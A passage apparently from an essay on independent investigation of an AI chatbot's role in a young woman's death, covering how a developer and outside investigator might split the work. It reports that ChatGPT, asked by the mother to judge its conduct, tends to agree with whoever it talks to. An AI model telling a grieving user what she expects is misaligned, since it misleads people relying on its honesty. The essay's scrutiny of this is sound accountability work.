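Until then, the developer and an outside investigator can divide the work. The developer runs the replays, because nobody else can. The investigator chooses which explanations to test, reads the log and the system records, and publishes a separate statement that the developer can't edit. The family should be able to reject the developer's choice of investigator. The account should say who paid, what the investigator asked to see and what the developer refused to show. Dr Halloran's disagreement over Day 11 gives readers more reason to trust the sample account than another page of test results would.

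An investigator who hopes for more work from the company may go easy on it, and one person can't check everything in a log of 270,000 messages. The company could reduce the first problem by having a university or a medical body appoint the investigator, and by paying the fee in advance.

Sophie Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, uploaded the manuscript of her book about her daughter to ChatGPT and asked it to judge its own conduct. According to Giacomazzo, it replied that it had done wrong and that "an apology is warranted", but it distinguished its failures from proof that it had caused Sophie's death. A good account should make the same distinction. The reply is very weak evidence, though, because the chatbot was responding to a grieving mother's manuscript and tends to agree with the person it is talking to. It also couldn't look up whether anyone at OpenAI had seen a flag.
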